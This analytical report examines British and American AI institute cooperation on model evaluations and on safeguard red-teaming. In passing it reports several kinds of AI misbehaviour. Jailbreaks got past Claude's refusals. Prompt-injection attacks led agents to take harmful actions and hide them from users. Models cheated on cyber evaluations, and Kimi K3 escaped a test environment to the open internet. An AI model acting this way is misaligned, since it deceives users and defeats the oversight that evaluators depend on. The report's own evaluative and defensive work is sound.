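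Partners also can't see the rules for which models the order covers, because RUSI notes that the threshold is classified. An allied institute can't easily plan its staff's time without knowing which models are covered. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September organisations from the American left and right jointly asked the administration to publish its AI security framework.

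### What cooperation costs

Even a partnership between equals takes staff time, as CSIS has pointed out, and small institutes probably lose the largest share of theirs. Suppose an institute has two partners and one employee spends a day a week on each. Those two days are 4% of the working time of a team of ten but only 0.2% for a team of 200. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for other reasons, warn UK AISI against overstretching its technical staff. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to developers, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. Supporters of cooperation would answer that dividing the tests between partners saves more time than the meetings take.

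Thurnherr warned of a monoculture in which evaluators share blind spots. Making Inspect an industry standard, as has been proposed, would increase this risk, because a flaw in how evaluators commonly use it could then mislead several governments at once. But Inspect is open source, so having more users would also mean more people who might notice the flaw.

The claim that UK AISI faces pressure to soften findings about a partner's companies is inferred from incentives. The institute relies on developers' goodwill, and Washington has already used a technology agreement as leverage in unrelated disputes. An official about to publish an embarrassing result might well worry about whether the institute will get to test the next model. In February 2025 a British minister said the institute must scrutinise all models, wherever they come from (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Supporters of cooperation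 have better evidence from August 2026, when UK AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the lab. The Next Web counts the institute among the most direct critics of how such agents behave. The institute therefore still criticises these companies' agents publicly, although outsiders can't see what it may have toned down or left out.

Sharing sensitive test material makes a leak more likely, because almost every extra copy adds risk. To use invented figures, if each institute had a 2% chance a year of leaking the material, and the risks were independent, four institutes holding it would have a 7.8% chance a year of at least one leak (1 − 0.98⁴). Onwurah's committee has asked for stronger research security in general, with a recent leak from Biobank in mind. Supporters of cooperation can point out that institutes don't have to share everything. Australia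 and Canada, for example, left classified information out of their memorandum.

### The questions in dispute

Supporters and sceptics differ on several questions of fact:

- Do joint tests find problems that the same institutes would have missed working separately?
- Do developers fix weaknesses in their safeguards because two governments tested them, or would one have been enough?
- Do pairs of countries develop better methods than they could get from open-source tools and the wider International Network?
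- Have governments exchanged enough staff, money or computing power to change what an institute can do?
- Has an agreement ever protected a partner's access to an unreleased model when Washington or a developer wanted to withhold it?
- Do allies warn each other about incidents earlier, or in more detail, than they would without these agreements?

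## Do joint model tests find more than separate ones?

Britain and the United States have published three joint evaluations of named AI models. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. No other pair of Five Eyes governments seems to have published one. The British and American evaluators mostly ran different tests from each other, so the reports are much better evidence that cooperation widens coverage than that it makes any single result more reliable.

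Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are outdated, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The reports on them are still useful because, unlike the Kimi K3 report, they record which institute ran which test.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. The American institute, then called US AISI, and UK AISI had tested it for a limited period and given Anthropic their findings before the launch. Four weeks after the launch, they published a technical report and a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The tests covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. According to the technical report, each institute ran independent tests, and the two worked together on method and on interpreting the findings.

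Most of the tests ran the model as an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The evaluators' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual machine and added the result to the next prompt. This continued until the model finished or reached the message limit. Both institutes used this loop, and US AISI ran its cyber and AI development tasks on Inspect, the British platform. Before the full run, each institute tried its set-up on practice tasks, checked the transcripts and fixed any faults it found.

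The institutes repeated the exercise with o1 and published the results on 18 December 2024, 13 days after OpenAI released the model. The table gives the main scores from both exercises. Figures in brackets are for the best other model the same institute tested.

| Test | Run by | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges, ten attempts each | US AISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
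| British cyber challenges, "technical non-expert" level, ten attempts each | UK AISI | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| British cyber challenges, "apprentice" level, ten attempts each | UK AISI | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine learning models, where the best human result is 100% | US AISI | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering tasks | UK AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning tasks | UK AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
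| Five sets of biology research questions | US AISI | Below human experts on three | Below human experts on four |
| Biology | UK AISI | Withheld | Withheld |
| Safeguards | Both | Often bypassed | Not tested |

US AISI gave each model 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark, on subjects such as laboratory protocols and DNA sequences. It also gave the models software for working with sequences, and with that help Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on the sequence questions. UK AISI assessed biology too, but chose not to publish its findings. That was probably sensible, but it means outsiders can't see whether the two institutes agreed in the field where a mistake could do the most harm.

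In the cyber challenges, a model has to find a hidden string on a deliberately vulnerable system. The institutes counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. On the American set, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 challenges and the best other model solved 14. On the 14 British challenges at apprentice level, Sonnet solved five and the best other model solved four. Sonnet was therefore one challenge behind in the American institute's published comparison and one ahead in the British institute's. Neither comparison seems to show a clear improvement, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

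All 40 American challenges were public, but UK AISI added 32 private ones, which were very unlikely to be in a model's training data. The models did slightly worse on the private challenges. UK AISI thought it had too few of them to measure the effect of memorised answers, but took the results as some evidence that memorisation didn't explain its main conclusions. It also had an expert help Sonnet with three challenges the model had failed, to see how much help it needed, but Sonnet still didn't finish any of them.

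Of the tests in the three reports, the safeguard tests come closest to one institute checking the other's result. UK AISI had developed a private jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, against the previous version of Sonnet. It tried this jailbreak on the new version with harmful requests from three categories of a public dataset, and the model complied 78% of the time on the first try and 98% within five tries. US AISI then used the same jailbreak and three others on requests from those categories.

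UK AISI measured only whether the model complied, and it listed the lack of a direct measure of quality as a weakness of most of its safeguard tests. US AISI instead rated how helpful each answer was, from 1 to 5. With each of the four jailbreaks, at least half the answers scored 4 or 5, but when evaluators asked for the harmful material without a jailbreak, 98% scored 1. A second team using a different measure therefore reached the same finding as UK AISI. It also found that many of the answers were detailed, which UK AISI's own question-and-answer tests would not have shown. US AISI could run this check because UK AISI shared a private attack, and institutes without an agreement might not do that.

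The two institutes left safeguard testing out of the o1 exercise a month later. UK AISI also had no time for an expert to work alongside the model. On the American side, cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency joined as reviewers, reading the transcripts and commenting on how realistic the challenges were.

The two institutes got different results when they tested o1's cyber ability. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that o1 solved 18 of the 40 American challenges, while the next best model solved 14. At the British non-expert level, however, o1 did worse than Sonnet, by about three challenges if the set still had 29. The American transcripts may explain the difference, since o1 solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that none of them had.

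This is a good example of what a second institute can add. A reader might have concluded that o1 was a clear advance in hacking from the American score alone, or a step back from the British score alone. Together the results suggest that o1 had improved mainly at one kind of puzzle. But UK AISI could have learned the same thing without a partner by running the American set, which anyone can download.

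Chance is another possible explanation. If two equally good models differ on four challenges, and each of those is a coin toss, one model will win all four one time in eight. Sonnet's scores also changed when each institute retested it for comparison with o1. Its British apprentice score rose from 36% to 46%, and its American score for improving machine learning models fell from 57% to 49%, although the model had more messages to work with. A ten-point gap between two institutes would mean little, because one institute's scores can change by that much in a month.

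### Kimi K3

UK AISI's publications list includes no other joint report with the Americans on a named model for the next 19 months. Their next one, published after the American institute had become US CAISI, covered a Chinese open-weight model that neither institute needed the developer's permission to test.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The timing was useful because Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, which nobody could recall once they were released. Moonshot later released them, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

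One of the evaluators' two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

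The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best American models did so six and seven times out of ten.

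One success in ten is still a concern, because if the true success rate is 10%, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. They also said a real attack would be harder, because the simulated network has no active defenders and nothing happens if the model sets off an alarm.

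Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models, so the comparison is of the models' full capabilities. It probably overstates the gap between what ordinary users can do with each model, because the public versions of the American models have those safeguards on.

It is fairly clear where the tests came from, but not who ran them. UK AISI built The Last Ones and had already used it in its own reports. Carnegie Mellon supplied ExploitBench. US CAISI seems to have supplied the method for placing Kimi K3 on a chart of cyber ability over time, since it had used a similar one on DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. The method assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). The analysts then find the values of θ and δ that best fit all the scores.

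In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and US CAISI credit every result to both institutes and don't report that either repeated the other's runs. GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps matches the point where it stalled in an earlier British report, so the evaluators may have reused those runs. The institutes may well have checked each other's work privately, but the published assessment contains no replication, so in this respect it is weaker than the 2024 safeguard tests.

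### What one institute finds alone

Each institute has also published reports on its own, which give at least a rough comparison.

| Model | Tested by | Days from release to publication | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | 28 (Anthropic had findings before release) | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards |
| o1 | Both | 13 (OpenAI had findings before release) | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
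| Kimi K3 | Both | 7 | One exploit benchmark and one simulated network |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | US CAISI | 36 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship, popularity |
| GLM-5.2 | US CAISI | 31 | General ability, cyber, safeguards, resistance to hijacking |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | About 21 to 34 for GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks and simulated networks |

The most natural comparison for the joint assessment of Kimi K3 is US CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the same company, Moonshot. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks in four subjects, checked how far it repeated Chinese Communist Party positions in four languages, and counted its downloads. The joint assessment came out in a fifth of the time but covered only cyber. Its narrow scope probably did more to make it fast than the involvement of a second institute. The evaluators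 also said that the way Moonshot was hosting Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run.

The two institutes' separate reports on GLM-5.2 are the best published check on either one's cyber results. In mid-July 2026, US CAISI (2026) judged the model's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, also rated it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. The teams used different sets of tasks, though they may have discussed their results first. Even so, the agreement between these separate tests is more informative than anything in the Kimi K3 assessment.

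The separate reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to reconcile. US CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the leading American models. UK AISI found that on narrow cyber tasks it matched a model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that wasn't among the leaders even then. The American estimate covers five subjects, but the British one covers only cyber. The American team also allowed one million tokens per cyber challenge, while the British team allowed 2.5 million and may have counted them differently. Neither report helps a minister who wants a single number for planning to reconcile the two. A joint report could have done so, which might have been more useful than another round of tests.

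UK AISI produced its most influential recent findings alone. In April 2026 it found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated attacks with many steps. Soon afterwards it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 narrow cyber tasks and on its simulated networks, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of those networks from start to finish. UK AISI concluded that the recent gains weren't confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI says the jumps in these two models led to international warnings. It evidently didn't need a second institute to find them, though it's impossible to say whether one would have found them sooner or found something else as well.

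A second government's name on a report can also make people more likely to believe it. The White House has told US CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST describes the centre as part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Readers outside the United States might reasonably be suspicious when the centre finds that a Chinese model is behind American ones. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), UK AISI's technical credibility is world-leading, so the institute's name on the assessment probably helped. But a second institute's name makes a finding more accurate only if that institute has checked the work.

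A joint report also has two publishers, which may matter more than it used to. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the US commerce secretary in August (Khanna, 2026). He cited press reports that US CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments, and that the White House had forced out two of its directors in four months. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing on censorship, which the Kimi K3 assessment doesn't cover. If these reports are right, a British partner could keep some findings public. But a government that doesn't want a finding published can also stop its institute from joining the test.

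### Mistakes that a partner did not catch

None of the three joint reports describes a case in which one institute corrected the other. They describe many corrections, but each institute appears to have been fixing its own tests or working around a problem in the model. In the Sonnet exercise, for example, UK AISI found that one of its tools kept timing out and that its prompts had left out information the model needed. Fixing these faults raised the scores.

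Both institutes seem to have missed one error. The summary of the British o1 results lists the model's score on the apprentice challenges as 46%, but the detailed section lists it as 36% on 13 challenges. A 36% score isn't possible with 13 challenges, because five out of 13 is 38% and four is 31%. The mistake is minor, and 46% (six out of 13) is probably correct. Still, the figure answered one of the report's main questions, and a partner closely checking the numbers would have noticed the error.

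Some errors affect both institutes at once. OpenAI gave both an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their agents, found remaining problems, adjusted them again and repeated the full set of tests. In a British test that deliberately includes faulty tools, o1 still succeeded only 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor. It is hard to believe that the newer model was really three times worse. Both institutes disclosed the problem and made no claims about other versions of o1. UK AISI added that it couldn't estimate the upper limit of the model's cyber ability.

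Critics could make a similar complaint about the joint assessment of Kimi K3. In its own report on open-weight models, UK AISI said it had probably slightly underestimated them because it hadn't tried to adapt its set-up to each one. The joint assessment used the same simulated network and token limit, so the same caution presumably applies. A fixed limit would also put models that need more tokens for the same work at a disadvantage. UK AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear.

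The institutes can reasonably reply that every model faced the same limit on the simulated network, and that a higher limit might have helped the American models too. Kimi K3 also trailed by a wide margin on both tests, and better prompting would have to add more than 40 points to its ExploitBench score to close the gap. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may really be weak in this area, possibly because Moonshot trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, which refuses advanced hacking requests, so it had few examples to learn from. Nobody has shown that this happened, and poor elicitation would also produce strong general scores and weak cyber scores.

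Kimi K3's scores could also be too high if the model cheated. Two days before the joint assessment, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The assessment doesn't mention whether anyone looked for cheating in Kimi K3's runs, including the single attempt in which it completed the attack.

The small samples weaken some conclusions more than others. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. With 41 tasks, the standard error for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench is at most about 7 points, so its 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 could be due to chance. The American models' lead of 44 points clearly isn't due to chance. But all 41 tasks concern the same software, V8, so a model that happens to be bad at V8 would look bad on all of them. The institutes acknowledged that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall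 cyber ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it came from this one benchmark.

A second institute could have helped with these problems by running more attempts or a third test on different software. Either would probably have been worth a delay of a few days. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro once the weights were released, but its list of publications up to 26 October includes no such report. In August, according to Khanna, outside researchers found that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. The joint assessment had reported no such behaviour. This shows that two government institutes can test a model together and miss something important about how it behaves. It doesn't mean they were careless, since they had only a week and were asking a different question.

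### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody can tell from these reports whether a joint test finds more than the same people would have found separately. The institutes chose different models for joint and solo tests, at different times and for different reasons. They haven't published how many staff worked on each one. They also talk to each other between tests, so cooperation may have improved even their solo reports. For instance, UK AISI might have improved its prompts for its solo test of GPT-5.5 because of something an American colleague said about o1.

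A fair comparison would be quite simple to arrange. Both institutes would test the same model with their own tools and write down what they found before speaking to each other. They could then publish how many problems each found alone and how many both found. To learn whether a partner adds more than extra testing time would, one institute would also need to keep testing alone for as many extra staff days as the partner spent. They would have to repeat this with several models, because the result for a single model could easily be luck.

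Repeating a result would be even easier. UK AISI estimates that one run of The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices. Ten runs with either model by a second team using its own prompts would therefore cost less than $1,000 in computing, plus staff time to set them up and read the transcripts.

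## What two governments' tests of company safeguards achieved

Any practical benefits of cooperation between governments should be easier to see in safeguard tests than in capability tests, because a safeguard test can lead to a fix as well as a finding. UK AISI and US CAISI both tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and the companies say they fixed many of the weaknesses the institutes found. But whenever a company says which institute's work led to a particular fix, it names only one institute.

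### What safeguards do, and why companies let governments attack them

Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop people misusing a model. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 to carry out tasks online for users, had several layers of safeguards against biological misuse. According to its system card, the safety document published with the product, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then picked out anything related to biology, and a slower model checked whether it was safe to show the user. OpenAI also scanned conversations for signs of misuse and banned offenders.

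Testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. These matter more than a jailbreak that gets a single harmful answer, because someone making a weapon would need help with many steps.

Both companies have their own testers and hire others, but they say governments bring expertise in national security. They probably also like being able to tell customers that two governments have tested their safeguards. UK AISI says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it does this work to help governments understand the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

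### OpenAI: two institutes, two projects

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes separate projects with the two institutes. In July 2025 US CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. It found two new vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. US CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

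The American team first thought these flaws were useless to an attacker, but changed its mind after further analysis that needed both conventional cybersecurity and machine learning skills. OpenAI doesn't mention any British role in the discovery.

UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse, and its work lasted longer. It started in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting OpenAI about once a week. OpenAI gave UK AISI models with some guardrails removed, prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine one part of the system at a time. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained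 some classifiers. OpenAI doesn't report how long these fixes took.

The system cards make it harder to divide credit between the two institutes. In the ChatGPT Agent system card, OpenAI reports that both had early access to prototypes for testing biological safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and patching, "they" found seven universal attacks, all of which OpenAI patched. "They" could mean both institutes, although the surrounding sentences are about UK AISI. The seven attacks probably overlap with the dozen or more reports, so adding the two figures would be a mistake. OpenAI still planned to give the testers its updated system, so the institutes had apparently not yet confirmed that the final patches worked.

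Both institutes also tested GPT-5's safeguards. US CAISI did so under what OpenAI calls a "newly signed, updated agreement". UK AISI found several ways past the model's own refusals, and one of them also got past every other layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still patching that one when it published the system card. The card doesn't describe any safeguard weakness found by US CAISI.

Other testers had less success with GPT-5. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours testing it in one week and did not find a full bypass that produced high-quality answers. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, collected 277 jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

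UK AISI's testers may have been more skilled, but they also had inside information that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI says that an ordinary user developing the same attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually been banned. The British result seems to come more from UK AISI's own skill and its access at OpenAI than from a second government's involvement.

### Anthropic: shared credit

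Credit is much harder to divide at Anthropic. The company says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the institutes each tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, under their "respective agreements". The work had developed over about a year and included tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

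Anthropic let government testers compare versions of a model that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. It also gave them details of the safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities and real-time classifier scores. During critical periods, the testers and the company were in contact every day.

Anthropic gives five examples of what the two governments' testers found. It patched one group of weaknesses and improved its detection of another. A third discovery led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only the single fault, which may be the most important result of the 2025 programme. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using a more recent jailbreak to make improvements.

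The company credits all five examples to "government red-teamers" and doesn't say which government employed them. It also gives no total and no repair times. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) confirms that his team at UK AISI found and reported attacks on the classifiers, but he doesn't discuss what the American testers contributed.

### Parallel work and combined work

Two institutes can test a company's system in parallel, each under its own agreement, or jointly, by developing attacks or analysing results together. The companies' accounts mostly describe parallel work, while the institutes emphasise partnership. US CAISI (2025) says its evaluations for the two companies were completed "in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute", and UK AISI says the results show the value of working with its US counterpart. Neither institute gives an example of a weakness that the two teams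 found together in this work.

US CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a joint exercise from a few months earlier. Hijacking means hiding instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent does what the attacker wants. The American institute organised the exercise with British red-teamers, and they targeted agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed attacks on a random subset of the tasks in a simulated office, then tried them on tasks they had held back. Their strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

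An evaluator who stopped at 11% would have badly overestimated the model's resistance. But as with the joint model tests, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the partner and how much from extra effort. Extra effort alone can matter a lot. In a separate test on five tasks, US CAISI raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% just by trying each attack 25 times.

| Work | Who did it | Arrangement | Reported result |
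|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published January 2025 | US and UK red-teamers | Combined | Attack success rose from 11% to 81%; no company repair reported |
| ChatGPT Agent product security, July 2025 | US CAISI | Alone | Two vulnerabilities, fixed within one business day |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, May–August 2025 | UK AISI; US CAISI also had access | Partly parallel, with named findings from UK AISI | More than a dozen reports; seven universal attacks patched; one on GPT-5 still being patched at publication |
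| Anthropic's classifiers, 2024–25 | Both | Separate agreements; joint work unclear | Five examples, one of which led to a redesign; no repair times |

One government's findings were therefore enough to get OpenAI to act. The company fixed the problems American testers found in a day, without needing a British report, and it acted on British findings that it doesn't credit to the US government. OpenAI did benefit from having two government testers, because one examined the product's security and the other examined biological misuse. But it could have had the same benefit without a signed agreement between the two governments, as long as each had an agreement with OpenAI.

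Supporters of cooperation can fairly point out that the companies see only part of what the institutes do for each other. US CAISI's July attack on ChatGPT Agent included hijacking, which its staff had practised with British colleagues about six months before. The British institute had also shared a private jailbreak for the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it already planned to work with its British counterpart on recommendations to the two companies, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Some of the skill behind the 2025 findings may have come from these exchanges.

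That seems plausible, but it concerns how good the testers were. The access and the repairs still came from each institute's dealings with the company. Most of the documented OpenAI fixes would probably have happened without cooperation between the governments, though perhaps a little later or in response to weaker attacks. For Anthropic, the published evidence doesn't support even a rough estimate of how much that cooperation contributed.

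The institutes could make more use of each other after a company fixes its safeguards. For instance, once OpenAI had patched the flaws that UK AISI's attacks exposed, an American team that hadn't seen those attacks could have tried to break the new version. None of the accounts describes such a check.

### A competition with shared data

The clearest joint project since then is a public competition on hijacking. Gray Swan hosted it in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes, and the two institutes then worked with the company and several developers on a paper about the results. US CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

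Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

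UK AISI helped sponsor the competition and design the scenarios, and US CAISI contributed to the analysis method. Both received the full data, while each developer received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The two governments can therefore see patterns across rival companies that no single company can see in its own share of the data.

With the pooled data, the researchers could test whether an attack on one model also works on others. They reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that different companies' models share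 some weaknesses.

A government with limited staff can save effort by developing attacks on the most resistant model first, because many of them will probably work on other models. An institute that holds the full data could also warn a company that an attack on a competitor's model also works on the company's model, though it is unclear whether either institute has done so.

Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and participants could adapt an idea that worked on one model for another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. A few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Participants could also see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn, and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

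The competition may also not have needed two governments. Gray Swan had the platform and the contestants, and the developers had the models. UK AISI had already run a competition with Gray Swan, and in both contests a model's capability was only weakly related to how well it resisted attack. The second institute says it improved the analysis, and both institutes now have the same attacks for future tests. This makes their results easier to compare but adds to the risk of a testing monoculture.

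The competition has at least continued into 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds that year, the latest in August. It names both governments' institutes among the partners that built the competition. New rounds matter because developers can train their models to resist old attacks.

### Who has checked the results

Almost all of this evidence comes from organisations that benefit if the work looks successful. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI published their accounts of the 2025 tests on the same day. The companies also chose which findings to disclose.

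The press coverage adds little independent evidence. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* mostly retells the companies' posts. It attributes the early doubts about the ChatGPT Agent flaws to OpenAI's engineers, although OpenAI attributes them to US CAISI. Its one outside expert, Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University, said he had found that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak, but this was a general impression and isn't evidence that the government tests caused the improvement.

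The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, looked at ChatGPT Agent more closely in *Risky Business*. It praised the extensive outside red-teaming for making the product's abilities and limits more transparent. Transparency is a different benefit from better safeguards, though, and NTI thought that whether OpenAI's framework could prevent misuse still depended on unanswered questions.

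UK AISI has published one measure of progress, a comparison in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to find one in the second. UK AISI credits this large improvement to extra layers of protection and more work by companies on finding and fixing jailbreaks, but it doesn't name the systems or isolate the effect of its own testing. Davies calls the time needed for an attack a "pretty rough metric".

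The gains are also narrow. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to get past those for other kinds of harmful requests. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Government testers cannot always verify a company's fixes. In 2026 UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. It has also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. If that search finds the easier ones, government testers will need to find weaknesses that it misses.

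## Shared methods: pairs of countries and the wider network

Shared methods should make it easier to reconcile results such as the separate British and American estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Governments have worked on these methods in pairs and through the International Network, and most of the published evidence comes from the Network.

### Why two good teams get different scores

A benchmark supplies questions and correct answers, but evaluators must still decide how to run the test. They write the prompt, which may include worked examples (called shots) or an instruction to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and cap the number of tokens it can produce. If the model works as an agent, they also pick its tools. A model that could have solved a problem may fail if the token cap cuts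 off its reasoning.

The rule for counting attempts can matter more than any of these. Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time, so its average score over many attempts is 20%. If the evaluators allow ten attempts and count any success as a pass, its chance of passing is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If they require success on most of the ten, its chance is below 1%. Counting any success is useful for assessing the risk from attackers, who can keep trying, while requiring success on most attempts is more useful to a bank that wants to rely on an agent.

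Scoring adds more variation. Marking software usually searches the output for a number or phrase and can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use a second model as a judge, which also makes mistakes. The company that hosts the model can affect the score too. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), providers may serve the same model with different limits on input length, or store its numbers less precisely to save money.

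### One model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes measured how much these choices matter. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, recorded their settings and met weekly to compare results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores on two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 tests reading, including some questions that the text doesn't answer. Both were probably too easy to separate the best models, but the institutes wanted to learn about the process of joint testing.

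| Benchmark | Institute | Settings | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Singapore | Eight examples, chain of thought | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 |
| GSM8K | UK | Eight examples, chain of thought | 94.8 ± 0.6 |
| GSM8K | US | Eight examples (the same as Singapore's), chain of thought | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
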